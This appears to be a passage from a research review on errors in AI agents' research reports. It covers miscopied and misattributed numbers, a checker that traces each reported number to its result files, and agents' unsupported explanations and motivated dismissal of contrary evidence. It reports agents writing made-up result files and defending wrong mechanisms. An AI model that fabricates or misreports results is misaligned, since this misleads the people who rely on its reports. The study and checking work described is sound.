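The test most relevant to reports was a small one in which a coding agent had to fetch data from a service that refused access, write the data to a file and check it. With the new method, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs and never wrote a results file. Without the method, it reported the problem in 67% of runs with one model and 50% with the other, and wrote a file of made-up results in 33% and 50% of runs, respectively. These percentages are rough because there were only six tasks per model.

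The software has to guess the kind of error from the error's wording, and it gave the right guidance for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's explicit errors. A version that was told the exact kind of each fault did 17 to 19 points better, even though its guidance was still inside the tool's output. Tool developers could supply that information by labelling each error as temporary, correctable or permanent. They should also state whether a call is safe to repeat, since retrying a payment that already went through could charge the customer twice.

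## Numbers that change or move between output and report

An agent can run every experiment, read every output correctly and still report a wrong number. In the binding example, a search of the agent's files would expose the changed mean of −8.5 because that value isn't in them. The search wouldn't expose −7.2, which is in the files but is B's mean, reported as A's. Misattributed numbers also seem to be common in papers written by agents.

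### How a value changes

A value can change when the model copies it, rounds it, calculates with it or adjusts it on purpose.

#### Copying

A model writes a number one token at a time and can get any token wrong. If it copies each number correctly with probability *q*, and the errors are independent, it copies a list of *N* numbers perfectly with probability *q*ᴺ. When *q* is 0.99, the probability of a perfect copy is 37% for 100 numbers, 5% for 300 and less than 1% for 500.

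*Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* starts from this model and finds it too optimistic. The study gave 11 open-weight models lists of numbers with 20 decimal places and asked for Python code assigning each number to its own variable. With 100 numbers, 41% of 2,200 runs were perfect, but none of the 4,400 runs with 300 or 500 numbers were. The average share of numbers copied correctly fell from 63% with 100 numbers to 16% with 300 and 7% with 500, so the models became less accurate on each number as the lists grew.

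These figures probably reflect missing numbers more than changed ones. The test only checked whether each number appeared exactly, so it counted an omission and a wrong digit the same way. More than half of the runs with 500 numbers contained none of them, and some models may have hit a limit on output length.

Stronger models also make copying errors. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.6. In one task, the models had to turn 200 to 500 comma-separated measurements into a Python list, which is close to what an agent does when it writes up data. All five models failed on a substantial share of inputs in this task and in a simpler one with strings of two symbols, and their accuracy on longer inputs often fell well below 50%.

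Wen and colleagues attribute the errors partly to copying by context, in which a model uses the surrounding text to keep track of its place. They argue that models combine this with copying by position, in which a model writes the 40th item by finding the 40th item in the source. The attention patterns of a small model they trained showed signs of both methods.

The copying in this test was harder than in most reports, because each list of measurements repeated a cycle of 2 to 10 values, and models copy repetitive text least accurately. Three of the five models also ran with reasoning turned off or set to low.

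Copying slips also tend to be near misses. At each step, a model gives every possible next token a score. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, measured the margin

Δ = score of the correct token − highest score of any other token

in Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. The margin was large for most tokens that the model copied correctly. When it wrote a wrong token in the middle of a passage, the correct one had usually scored only slightly lower. Their add-on, CopyGen, adjusts the scores in these close cases and raised the share of exact copies by about 35% in relative terms, averaged over three small models. It needs access to the model's internal scores, so people who use a closed model through an interface can't install it.

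Models rarely miscopy individual numbers. Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025), in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for copying errors in answers to word problems with numbers in the millions. One example was 1,337,042 copied as 13,337,042, with an extra 3. The worst of nine models made such errors in four of 100 sampled answers, and GPT-4o made none.

#### Rounding and arithmetic

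Rounding errors can have causes other than poor arithmetic, as when agents in the PHREEQC study by Zhang and colleagues cut 2.75065 to 2.750. Errors can also arise when an agent does a calculation in its prose. Suppose two classifiers score 0.8714 and 0.8432, and the report gives the improvement as 2.82 percentage points. The agent may have computed the difference with a tool or produced it while writing the sentence.

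Shrestha and colleagues found that models made more arithmetic errors as the numbers in a word problem grew. The models often got the failed calculations right when given them separately. Because only failed calculations were retested, some improvement was likely whatever the cause. Reasoning models were already much better at the time, and OpenAI's o3-mini made only three arithmetic or copying errors in 600 problems.

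Later models still struggled with long numbers when they had no tools, and *AI-rithmetic* (2026) found that all the frontier models it tested added poorly as the numbers got longer. Misaligned digits and wrong carries made up 63% of GPT-5's errors, 88% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Reports seldom require sums this long, but an agent that can run code has no reason to do even short ones in prose. A calculated value is also hard to check later if the agent never saves it.

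#### Deliberate adjustment

An agent could also change a number on purpose, for example to match a published result. A single wrong digit looks the same whether the change was deliberate or not. A statement of intent in the trace would settle the question. Errors across many numbers could also suggest intent if most of them favor the agent's own method, since accidental errors should hurt it about as often as they help.

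### Real numbers in the wrong place

To find out where unsupported numbers come from, Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers by hand. The numbers came from 18 papers that agents had written for the benchmark in *Into the Unknown*. For each one, an annotator read the surrounding text and the three closest matches from the agent's result files, and could search other files too. The labels were:

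- *traceable*, if a result file gave this value for the quantity described (158 numbers);
- *wrong source*, if the value appeared only for a different experiment, metric, run, dataset or statistic (47);
- *not found*, if no available file supported the value (6);
- *not a claim*, if the number was a setting rather than a result, or the software had extracted it by mistake (45).

That leaves 211 reported results, of which 53 were unsupported. Of the unsupported results, 47 existed somewhere in the agent's files under another description. The sample deliberately included extra numbers that an automatic checker had approved. After weighting to correct for this, 81% of unsupported numbers had a wrong source.

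The table gives examples of the recurring patterns.

| Pattern | What the paper reported | Where the value occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong statistic | An error of 0.045 for the proposed method | A standard deviation of 0.0453 from a different run |
| Wrong method | A fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The baseline's final fidelity |
| Wrong aggregation | A mean error over three seeds | The error for one seed, or the absolute error instead of the relative one |
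| Wrong condition | An error of 0.144 for the control | The error for another arm of the experiment, 0.1437 |
| Unrelated line | A cost multiplier of 1.57 | A timer reading of 1.57 seconds |
| Setting, not result | A result of 0.1000 | A value in a training configuration |

Some of these mistakes could change a paper's conclusion. If a paper reports the baseline's fidelity as the proposed method's, it can't show whether the proposed method is better. Reporting one seed's result as an average of three hides how much the result varies between runs, even if the value is close to the true mean.

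The labels are fairly reliable. A second annotator independently labelled 48 of the numbers and agreed closely with the first (kappa 0.89). Kappa was 0.75 before the first annotator revised four labels after a check against the written rules. The first annotator also relabelled 20 numbers without seeing the original labels and changed five of them, each time to "wrong source", so the annotator may have missed some misattributed numbers the first time. Both annotators belonged to the research team, and all the papers came from one benchmark.

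#### Why an agent might pick the wrong number

Copying by context is one possible explanation for misplaced numbers. If a results file has nearly identical entries for two methods, a model that finds its place by matching nearby text could continue from the wrong entry, copying every digit correctly but reporting the wrong method's result.

The wording around a number may also affect whether a model copies it. *The Readout Shortcut* (2026) placed a wrong number just before small models gave their answer to an arithmetic problem. The models copied the number in 26% to 45% of cases when it stood alone, and in 77% to 85% when "actually it should be" came before it. An agent might also pick up a number because it appears where the answer would normally be. The models had only one to three billion parameters, so this is weak evidence about the much larger models that write papers.

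#### What a match in the files can show

The 81% figure is less certain than it looks, because almost any short number appears somewhere in an agent's files. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues changed reported numbers by seven units in the last decimal place and searched the files for these false values, about 88% still matched an entry.

The count of matches can't by itself rule out invention. If the agents had invented all 53 unsupported numbers, chance matches at a rate of 88% would have produced about 47 hits (53 × 0.88), the number the annotators labelled "wrong source". This comparison is rough because the false values were close to real results, so they probably matched more often than invented numbers would, and because the rate fell to 72% when the search ignored large blocks of raw data.

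The content of the matches is better evidence. If a fidelity reported in a paper matches the baseline's fidelity, the agent may well have taken it from there. A timer reading of 1.57 seconds is much less likely to be the source of a matching cost multiplier. Alfaqeeh and colleagues say that a few matches are with unrelated lines, but they don't count each kind of match. Misattribution is probably a major cause of unsupported numbers in these papers, though its exact share is uncertain.

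The absence of a match also doesn't prove that an agent invented a number. Some of the six numbers without a match came from earlier literature, others looked like values the agent had worked out while writing and never saved, and a few had no apparent source. An agent might also have seen a result printed on the command line without saving it to a file, so the number would be in the trace but not in the result files. Alfaqeeh and colleagues concluded that the files didn't give them enough evidence to call any of the six fabricated.

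### Consistency checks: statcheck and GRIM

Researchers checked reported numbers automatically long before agents wrote papers. Two well-known tools from psychology, which Alfaqeeh and colleagues compare with their own, work from the paper alone.

The first, statcheck, recomputes *p*-values from the test statistics that psychology papers usually report with them, and flags any disagreement. A study that ran it on roughly 250,000 *p*-values found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers.

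The GRIM test checks whether a reported mean is possible for the sample size. If 20 people each give a whole-number rating, the total is a whole number and the mean must be a multiple of 1/20, or 0.05, so a reported mean of 3.47 can't be right. The same reasoning works for a classifier's accuracy. On a test set of 200 items, accuracy must be a multiple of 0.005, so a reported 0.8714 would be impossible.

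Both tools can catch a changed value, but a misattributed number will often pass. If a paper gives classifier B's accuracy as A's, and both classifiers were tested on the same data, the value is possible for either one. The paper can still be internally consistent because the mistake happened before the number reached it. To detect the mistake, a checker has to compare the paper with the results of the run it describes.

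With agents, those results are often available. Fei and colleagues found that the evidence against most false claims was in the agent's run directory, but nothing in the process required the agent to compare its report with the files there.

### Tracing a number to its source, step by step

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that makes this comparison without a language model. It first collects every number in the paper that has at least two significant digits and a decimal point, percent sign or exponent. It skips plain integers, which are mostly counts and years. For each number, it stores the nearby words or, if the number is in a table, the row label, column header and caption.

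It then collects the numbers in the agent's result files and logs, and the labels that describe them. It excludes the paper, the code and the agent's notes, since otherwise a number could count as evidence for itself. An early version had this flaw because it indexed a rendered copy of the paper.

The checker then takes each number through four steps.

1. **Match the value.** A recorded value *u* matches a reported value *v* with *d* decimal places if it rounds to it:

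   |*u* − *v*| ≤ ½ × 10⁻ᵈ

   For percentages, the checker also tries 100 × *u*, so a recorded 0.0804 matches a reported 8.04%.

2. **Compare the contexts.** Let *C* be the set of informative words around the reported number and *E* the set of words that label the recorded value. The score for that pair is

   *s* = |*C* ∩ *E*| / (√|*C* ∪ *E*| × √|*C*|)

   where |*C* ∩ *E*| is the number of words the two sets share and |*C* ∪ *E*| is the number of different words in both together. The checker keeps the highest score, *S*, among all the matching entries, ignoring large blocks of raw data.

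3. **Try decoys.** The checker repeats the first two steps with ten false values. These differ from the reported number by 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 units in the last decimal place, in either direction. For 0.4583, they run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. It then calculates

   *p* = (1 + number of decoys that score at least *S*) / 11

*p* is 1/11, or about 0.09, if the real value beats every decoy, and at least 0.18 if any decoy does as well.

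4. **Give a verdict.** The checker certifies the number if *S* is at least 0.12 and *p* is at most 0.1. If it finds no match outside the raw data, it labels the number "untraced". Any other number is "unattributed", which means that the value exists but the checker can't tie it to the result described.

The score in step 2 rewards shared words and penalises long, generic labels. Suppose a number's context has nine informative words, a matching entry's label has four, and they share three. Together they contain ten different words, so the score is 3 / (√10 × √9), or about 0.32, well above the threshold.

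#### Two numbers from real papers

One agent's paper gave a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 bits. Two recorded values matched, and the better match was 0.87487, stored as "half_chain_entropy_bits". It differs from the reported value by 0.00003, within the permitted 0.00005. Its context score was 0.38, higher than any decoy's, so the checker certified the number. The annotator also judged it traceable.

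Another paper gave an encoder's result as 0.1000. It matched 24 entries in the agent's files, so a simple search would have accepted it. But the best match, a configuration setting, scored 0.11, just below the threshold, so the checker left the number unattributed. The annotator had labelled it "wrong source". Alfaqeeh and colleagues had fixed the threshold before they labelled any numbers, so they could not have chosen it to fit the labels.

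### How well the checker works

The table compares four ways of checking the 211 hand-labelled results. The language model in the last row was Claude Opus 5.5, which received the same guide, text and candidate matches as the annotators.

| Method | Accepted, of 158 traceable numbers | Accepted, of 53 unsupported numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Value appears anywhere in the files | 158 | 50 |
| Value and context score, without decoys | 95 | 8 |
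| Full checker | 78 | 7 |
| Language model | About 150 | 19 |

Searching for the value alone catches few unsupported numbers. After weighting, this check accepted 95% of the unsupported numbers in the papers Alfaqeeh and colleagues used for development and 87% in a separate set held back for testing.

The full checker was right in 78 of the 85 cases it certified, or 92% (95% confidence interval 84% to 97%). It was just as precise on the held-back papers, with 27 correct certifications out of 29. However, it finds only about a third of traceable numbers. The share is about half in the table's raw counts because the sample contained extra certified numbers.

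Most of the checker's improvement over a simple search comes from comparing contexts. The decoys made it no more precise against the human labels and caused it to miss more traceable numbers. However, they help it reject values that don't exist in the results. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested the checker on known false values, the decoys reduced the share it certified from 18.9% to 1.3%. Someone worried only about misattribution could leave the decoys out, but an auditor looking for invented numbers should keep them.

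Claude accepted nearly all the traceable numbers and rejected all six that had no match, but it also accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed ones. The two methods work well together. Of the 129 numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues had not used for tuning, both methods accepted 52, and 51 of those were traceable. An auditor could use the checker first, then have a language model sort the remaining numbers for human review.

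#### Why an uncertified number is not necessarily wrong

Most of the numbers the checker did not certify were traceable (61 of 95 in the development papers and 19 of 31 in the held-back ones), so a journal that rejected every uncertified number would be wrong in most cases.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 37 traceable numbers that the checker had failed to certify. In 13 cases, the checker found the right entry but its score was slightly too low, typically because the sentence contained several results and most of its words described the others. In six, the file held so many similar results that the decoys matched equally well. In the remaining 18, a different entry scored higher, such as a line from a log or a value with a generic name. So an agent can report a number correctly and still fail the check because it labelled its files badly.

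#### Comparing agents

This also makes the checker a poor way to rank agents. Across 99 papers, it certified an average of 76% of GPT-6-Astra's numbers and 63% of GPT-5.6-Sol's, but only 8% to 17% for each of the other seven agents. Alfaqeeh and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in how traceable the agents' numbers are. They argue that the checker works equally well across agents, because it certified about half of the labelled traceable numbers for both GPT-5.6-Sol and the other agents combined.

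The labelled sample was chosen so that about 40% of it consisted of certified numbers, which would make the agents look more alike than they are. If 92% of the certifications for GPT-5.6-Sol are correct, at least 58% of all its numbers are both traceable and certified. The checker must therefore find at least 58% of that agent's traceable numbers, compared with about a third overall. Clearer file labels and simpler sentences probably explain some of the gap.

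Claude Opus 5.5's results depended heavily on the choice of check. The benchmark's judge rated its papers almost as highly for integrity as GPT-5.6-Sol's, but the checker certified only 14% of its numbers. The judge applied only two or three criteria on number traceability per paper, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues hypothesize that it looked mainly at headline results, which this agent usually reported correctly. They read 14 of the uncertified numbers and found some that were traceable, in sentences crowded with other numbers, and some that the agent had calculated while writing.

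Even a certified number may come from a bad experiment. Fei and colleagues describe a run in which an agent had to search for the best configuration of a quantum error-correcting code. Its script output a precomputed answer by default and searched only if the user changed a setting. If a script like that wrote a number to a well-labelled result file, the checker would certify the number.

### Keeping numbers attached to their runs

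The most direct remedy is to have code insert the results instead of the model typing them. In *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (2023), the model writes a reference to a field in the data, and code replaces it with the value. An agent would write "A averages {A.mean_score}", and the report would read "A averages −8.05". The reference can also contain a calculation, such as adding the scores of two quarters to get a basketball team's half-time total. This prevents copying and arithmetic errors in prose, and the same code can handle rounding. Many of the agents that Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied already inserted some computed values in a similar way.

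Insertion can't prevent every misattribution, because the model still writes the reference. If it puts "{B.mean_score}" in a sentence about A, the code will insert −7.2 without an error. The reference still records where the number came from, so a reviewer can see the mistake without searching thousands of entries. Alfaqeeh and colleagues expect generating reports from result files to remove most of the misattribution they found, but they didn't test this.

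Each stored result should therefore identify its run, method, dataset, metric and statistic. In the binding example, the entry for −8.05 would label it as the mean score for variant A over runs 1 and 2. Software could then flag a sentence about A that refers to an entry for B. If a script calculates every average from named runs, it can also return an error instead of a three-seed mean when only one seed has finished.

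Some systems already restrict where a report's numbers can come from. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), AI agents reanalyse published empirical studies, and each report must pass several checks. One requires an audited script to generate every number, so any number supplied by the agent fails. The audit is essential because a script can also insert the wrong statistic.

A badly integrated check can make a report worse. *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an automated research system that kept a registry of verified numbers and blanked out table cells it couldn't verify. In one paper, the abstract gave a bacterial growth rate of 0.4678 per hour, but the matching table cell contained only dashes. Another table bolded a blank cell as the best result. The agent had measured the missing values, and they would have passed verification if it had filled the cells from the registry.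 The text and tables should draw on the same stored values, so that a failed check affects both.

Outsiders can trace a reported number to the run that produced it only if the developers release the run's records. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, found that 83% of the systems have public code but only 38% have public seeds and execution traces. With the code alone, a reader can see how a result might have been produced but can't check whether the reported number came from running it.

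## Explanations that the outputs do not support

A report can give every number correctly, attach each one to the right run and still explain them wrongly. In the binding example, the scores of −8.05 and −7.2 would pass any provenance check, but the hydrogen bond offered to explain them would still be unsupported. This matters because readers use the explanation to predict what will happen in untested cases.

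Sometimes the agent's own data contradict its interpretation, and anyone who looks at the data can see the mistake. Suppose the report says that A leads B only because of one lucky run, but more negative scores are better and both of A's are more negative than all three of B's. A would still lead if either of its runs were removed.

An agent may also generalise beyond what it tested. If the program scored A and B against a single target molecule, the claim that "A binds more strongly than B to every molecule in this family" is only a prediction. The trace does not contradict the claim, because it covers only one target.

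Or the agent may name a cause that no tool examined, such as the hydrogen bond. The trace then contains no evidence either way.

### What the word "confabulation" implies

In neurology, confabulation means giving a false account without intending to deceive. A patient with severe memory loss may describe a shopping trip that never took place and believe it happened. An agent's unsupported explanation resembles this because it fills a gap with something plausible.

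Calling a model's explanation confabulated means that the tool outputs don't support it, whatever produced it. The label doesn't imply that the model believes the explanation, as a patient who confabulates would, or rule out an attempt to mislead.

### The particle-detector study

In *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Eulig (2026) gave coding agents a physics problem in which an answer can look right but rest on the wrong physics. The agents used Geant4, a program that simulates particles passing through matter, to model a single light detector in glacial ice. Muons and electrons both produce light as they cross the ice, and the agents had to find out whether the photons' arrival times at the detector could be used to tell the two particles apart.

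A muon travels in a straight line and emits light in a cone at a fixed angle. Direct light reaches the detector from only a short stretch of the track, so it arrives in a burst a few nanoseconds wide, followed by a thin tail of later photons. An electron sets off a compact shower of particles, whose light arrives over about 10 nanoseconds.

A good way to tell them apart is therefore the fraction of photons that arrive soon after the first one:

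f(W) = (photons arriving less than W after the first) / (all photons in the event)

With W set to 1 nanosecond, this fraction is higher for muons at 10 and 20 metres from the particle's path. At 25 metres, only about four photons per event reach the detector, too few for a run of 50 events to give a reliable answer. The obvious alternative measure is the standard deviation of the arrival times, which is about the same for both particles at 10 metres and 2 to 4 nanoseconds larger for muons at 20 and 25 metres.

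Eulig wrote four prompts and ran each one five times with Claude Opus 4.6, then once each with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table shows how many times the model used a wrong mechanism to defend a result that looked right.

| Prompt | What the agent received | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | The question, the simulator and a free choice of distances from 10 to 25 metres | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
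| Scaffold | The question, three fixed distances and five compulsory steps, including a section titled "What could be wrong" | 0 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| Answer supplied | The formula for the early fraction and the physics behind it | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Planted belief | Background that wrongly said electrons produce more early light | 1 of 5 | 1 of 2 |
| Total | | 4 of 20 | 3 of 8 |

A run counted if its final report defended a measurement with physics that its own data contradicted, or if it stated a general rule after testing only one or two conditions. The measurement also had to work at the distances the agent presented as evidence. One Gemini 2.5 Pro run failed this requirement because the agent claimed to separate the particles almost completely at 10 metres, but its data gave a score of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Eulig counted that run as an ordinary failure.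 Reports that offered no mechanism, such as those that simply counted photons, did not qualify either.

#### Early photons

Three of the open-ended agents noticed that early light mattered, but they measured it over the first 20–25% of the time between each event's first and last photons, so the window's length varied from event to event. At 10 metres, this window contained an average of 92% of the photons in an electron event and 69% of those in a muon event. The agents concluded that the electron's compact shower concentrated its light at the leading edge.

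When Eulig applied a fixed 1-nanosecond window to the same events, the order reversed, with 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons, and the muons had the sharper leading edge.

The stretching window mostly reflected the number of photons. At 10 metres, a typical electron event had 114 photons and a typical muon event had 14. With more photons, one is more likely to arrive very late, and a single late photon lengthens the window. The window is a quarter of the range, so if the last photon arrives after 200 nanoseconds, it is 50 nanoseconds long and takes in the whole shower, but if the last photon arrives after 20 nanoseconds, it is only 5 nanoseconds long.

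At 25 metres, where both particles produced about four photons per event, the difference disappeared, and both fractions were 0.51. In a larger sample pooled from other runs, the fraction was slightly higher for muons, at 0.53 against 0.48.

The agents correctly identified where the measurement worked but gave the wrong explanation for why. They reported 0.92 and 0.69 accurately and knew how they had defined the window, so they had neither altered numbers nor misread outputs. They had also noticed that the difference faded with distance, and they limited their claims accordingly.

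#### Rejecting one false belief and defending another

All five Claude agents that received the planted belief tested and rejected it. One of them then chose the spread of arrival times as its best measurement. It explained that the geometry of a muon's track produces a spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds. But in its own table, the spread for muons at 10 metres was 6.73 nanoseconds, barely more than the 6.52 for electrons.

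The same agent dismissed the early fraction because it said the direction was unreliable. But in its table, muons had the higher fraction at every distance: 0.365 against 0.170 at 10 metres, 0.365 against 0.200 at 20 metres and 0.363 against 0.338 at 25 metres. An agent that gives up a false belief from someone else may still fail to check its own explanation.

Another agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro, based a backwards rule on its wrong explanation that muons always have the wider spread. It classified an event at 10 metres as a muon if the spread exceeded 3.79 nanoseconds. In its own data at that distance, the average spread was 4.27 nanoseconds for muons and 5.98 for electrons, so electrons were more likely than muons to exceed the threshold.

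#### How much 28 runs can show

Eulig claims only that this failure happens, not how often. The figure of 4 in 20 depends on the mix of prompts, since five of the 20 agents received the answer in advance. The study used one simulator, and the Gemini agents ran in a different harness from the Claude agents, so differences between them could come from the model or the harness. All three models are also well behind the current ones.

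Eulig coded every run alone, after the runs had finished. Other researchers can recompute the numbers from the released data, but deciding what a report claims about a mechanism takes judgement, and a second coder might have judged differently.

One of the seven cases is weaker than the rest. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote that muons have a wider spread than electrons. Its data showed this at 10 and 20 metres, but at 25 metres the spread was 8.04 nanoseconds for muons and 8.89 for electrons. The agent attributed the reversal to "increased photon scattering", which it had not tested and had no evidence for, and still called the measurement robust. When Eulig pooled the runs, muons had the wider spread at 25 metres too, so the agent's claim was right at that distance and its contrary result was noise.

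The study also can't establish the agents' intent. Eulig describes their stated reasoning as a faithful account of how they reached their conclusions, but lists as a limitation that nobody verified this. An agent could have picked its measurement for some other reason and written the physics explanation afterwards.

### Explaining away contrary evidence

Agents sometimes keep an explanation after finding evidence against it. Fei and colleagues describe an agent that tested whether models could classify slip signals in simulated data. No model exceeded 85% accuracy, and the agent reported that its hypothesis was refuted.

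In its discussion, the agent called it "plausible" that the simulated data were harder than real data, then dismissed the possibility with three arguments, none of which addressed how hard the data were. An earlier version of its experiment, with stronger slip signals, had reached 100% accuracy. Even if the final accuracy figures were all correct, they were evidence only that the agent had made the signals very weak.

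Fei and colleagues call this the "motivated-dismissal form" of confirmation bias. Another agent dismissed its evidence more openly. It reported that a simple model forecast energy use with 22.4% less error than a neural network, but the network had barely learned anything. The agent called this main finding "uninterpretable" in its review section, and then opened the abstract with it.

The automatic judge found that in 60.8% of the 800 runs, the agent acknowledged contrary evidence and then ignored it. It also found that in 77.5% of runs the agent drew a conclusion that the method did not support, and that in 82.5% the agent identified a serious flaw during its review but did not fix it. The last figure is less certain because the human experts found it harder to agree on such failures.

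#### The same data under different labels

*Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (Yang, 2026) tested whether an agent's prior beliefs affect how it treats evidence. In one of three tasks, four agents analysed 20,000 synthetic health records to decide whether an exposure caused throat cancer. The records were identical each time, but the exposure was labelled alcohol, COVID-19 vaccination or "X". In a separate test, all four agents had rated alcohol the most likely cause and vaccination the least likely.

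The exposure did cause cancer in these data. Adjusting only for patients' characteristics before the exposure gave an odds ratio of about 1.8 to 1.9, where 1 means no effect. Also adjusting for doctor's visits and medication made the effect look smaller, but that adjustment was a mistake because both came after the exposure.

Claude Opus 4.8 chose the mistaken adjustment in 66% of runs about vaccination and 6% of runs about alcohol. GLM-5.2 chose it in 72% and 40%, and GPT-5.6 Sol never chose it. An agent that picked the wrong analysis could copy its odds ratio correctly from the output and still reach the wrong conclusion.

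Demanding more evidence for an unlikely claim can be rational, so a difference between the labels doesn't prove bias. Yang therefore created a second dataset in which the exposure had no effect but the mistaken adjustment made it look harmful. On this dataset, GLM-5.2 chose that adjustment in 20% of the alcohol runs and none of the vaccination runs. Gemini 3.5 Flash showed the same reversal with smaller percentages. If these agents had simply thought that alcohol and vaccination call for different methods, their preference should not have reversed with the data.

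Claude Opus 4.8 never chose the mistaken adjustment in the second dataset. Yang calls the evidence for motivated reasoning suggestive. "Motivated" here refers to a pattern in what evidence an agent uses, whether or not the agent wants anything.

### Accuracy by kind of statement

Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) evaluated interpretation separately from analysis in reports by Kosmos, a system that spends up to 12 hours analysing a dataset and searching the scientific literature before writing. They asked expert scientists to check 102 statements from three reports. The experts repeated the analysis or searched the literature themselves, without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited.

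| Kind of statement | Accurate | Count implied by the percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Literature review | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Synthesis of the two | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

Synthesis statements did much worse than the others, but there were only 19 of them. The 95% confidence interval for 11 out of 19 is about 34% to 80%. The gap is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

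These figures also don't quite measure confabulation, because the experts judged whether a statement was accurate, not whether Kosmos's own outputs supported it. A statement about a hydrogen bond would have counted as accurate if the experts had found the bond in the literature, even if Kosmos had never looked for it.

Mitchener and colleagues suggest that Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones, and their evaluators noted that it makes excessively strong claims. In one of their examples, the numbers were right but the claim went beyond the data. Kosmos analysed chemicals in the brains of cooled mice and found that the levels of some nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, had risen. Its measurements matched a separate human analysis almost exactly. It concluded that the cells were recycling old nucleotides and ruled out that they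 were making new ones.

The dataset couldn't rule that out, because it recorded the amount of each chemical at only one moment. Finding out how fast cells make a chemical requires measurements over time. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that the conclusion was not definitive. Kosmos links every statement in its reports to an analysis or a paper, but a link to the source doesn't show whether the evidence was enough.

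### Why comparing the report with the trace is not enough

A reader can sometimes find evidence in the agent's own tables that contradicts its explanation, as with the muon spread of 6.73 nanoseconds. In the early-photon case, the agents never computed the fraction for a fixed window, so a reader would have to think to calculate the refuting figures from the raw photon times. The evidence needed to check an untested generalisation or an unexamined cause may not exist yet.

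Labelling doesn't solve the problem either. Basu's receipts caught most inferences presented as tool outputs, but a correctly labelled inference can still be wrong. Eulig warns that models reviewing or debating an argument work from its stated reasoning, so they can approve one that is coherent but false. The checks below use evidence from outside the argument.

#### Predict the result under new conditions

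Eulig's regime-shift check turns an explanation into a prediction and tests it under conditions that the agent did not use to justify it:

1. Find the explanation in the report, such as "a muon's long track spreads out its light".
2. Derive a prediction with a direction, such as "muons have a wider spread than electrons at 10 metres".
3. Look for data from those conditions in the trace, or run the simulation once more.
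4. Compare the prediction with the data, and send the claim to a human reviewer if they disagree.

Testing what each explanation predicted flagged four of the seven wrong-mechanism cases, and the data needed for the test already existed in all four. The test takes little work and doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. But a wrong explanation can still make a correct prediction, so passing the test doesn't prove an explanation right.

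The new conditions also need enough data. The early fraction with a fixed window is a sound measurement, but at 25 metres it put the particles in the wrong order in 11 of 26 single runs because so few photons arrived. A check based on one such run would have rejected a good explanation about two times in five. Simulating more events would reduce these errors.

#### Recompute a rival quantity

Eulig caught the other three cases by recomputing early light with the fixed window. This check requires knowing which quantity to compute, so it suits replications and well-understood physics better than new discoveries. Eulig designed both checks after coding the runs, so their success on all seven cases doesn't show how many cases they would catch in a new study.

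When the right quantity is unknown, a proposed one can be compared with random ones. *When AI Does Science* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2025) used this method to audit three hypotheses that Kosmos had proposed about radiation and cancer. One was that the activity of a gene called CDO1 predicts how strongly breast cancer cells switch on certain other genes after radiation. The correlation across 16 cell lines was 0.70, and only 0.39% of 10,000 random genes had a correlation at least as strong. OGT, a second gene that Kosmos had named in the same hypothesis, had a correlation of 0.23, and 34.1% of random genes had one at least as strong.

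Another hypothesis linked five DNA-repair genes to the response of p53, a gene that helps protect against cancer. The correlation was −0.40, and 75.6% of random five-gene sets correlated at least as strongly. Nusrat and Nusrat call this hypothesis refuted, but "unsupported" would be fairer because they had complete data for only four cell lines. With four points, a perfect rank correlation, positive or negative, would occur by chance about 8% of the time (2 of the 24 possible orderings), so the test could hardly have supported the hypothesis at the usual 5% threshold.

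The third hypothesis was a 12-gene signature for predicting the return of prostate cancer. It ranked patients by risk better than about 98% of random signatures, but its effect size was unremarkable. Random genes are also an imperfect comparison because genes in the same pathway tend to vary together. Nusrat and Nusrat used the same datasets as Kosmos, so even CDO1 still needs to be tested on new data.

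#### Run an experiment that could refute the claim

To test a cause, an experiment has to change it. In the binding example, the agent could alter A so that it can no longer form the hydrogen bond and run the program again. If the score stays near −8.05, the bond doesn't explain A's better score. If the score rises to around −7.2, the result supports the explanation, although the alteration might also have changed something else in the protein.

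Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, argue that an agent's result is incomplete without the agent's best attempt to disprove it. They add that agents make analyses so easy to run that there is little excuse for leaving this attempt out.

In an experiment designed to show how easily an agent can support either side of a question, two agents analysed the same US health survey. One was told to find a link between higher vitamin D and less depression, and the other to find no link. Both had to use defensible methods, and both succeeded. The first reported that depression scores were 0.045 points lower for every additional 10 nmol/L of vitamin D, and the second reported almost no change.

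The two results conflict less than they seem to. On the same scale, the second agent's confidence interval runs from −0.050 to +0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate. The second analysis was too imprecise to rule out the link, so a report that treated it as evidence against the link would overinterpret it.

Fa and Culjak point to POPPER, a system of agents that designs a series of tests to challenge a hypothesis. It expresses each result as an e-value, a measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 when there is no real effect. The system can combine e-values from successive tests by multiplying them:

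E = e₁ × e₂ × … × eₙ

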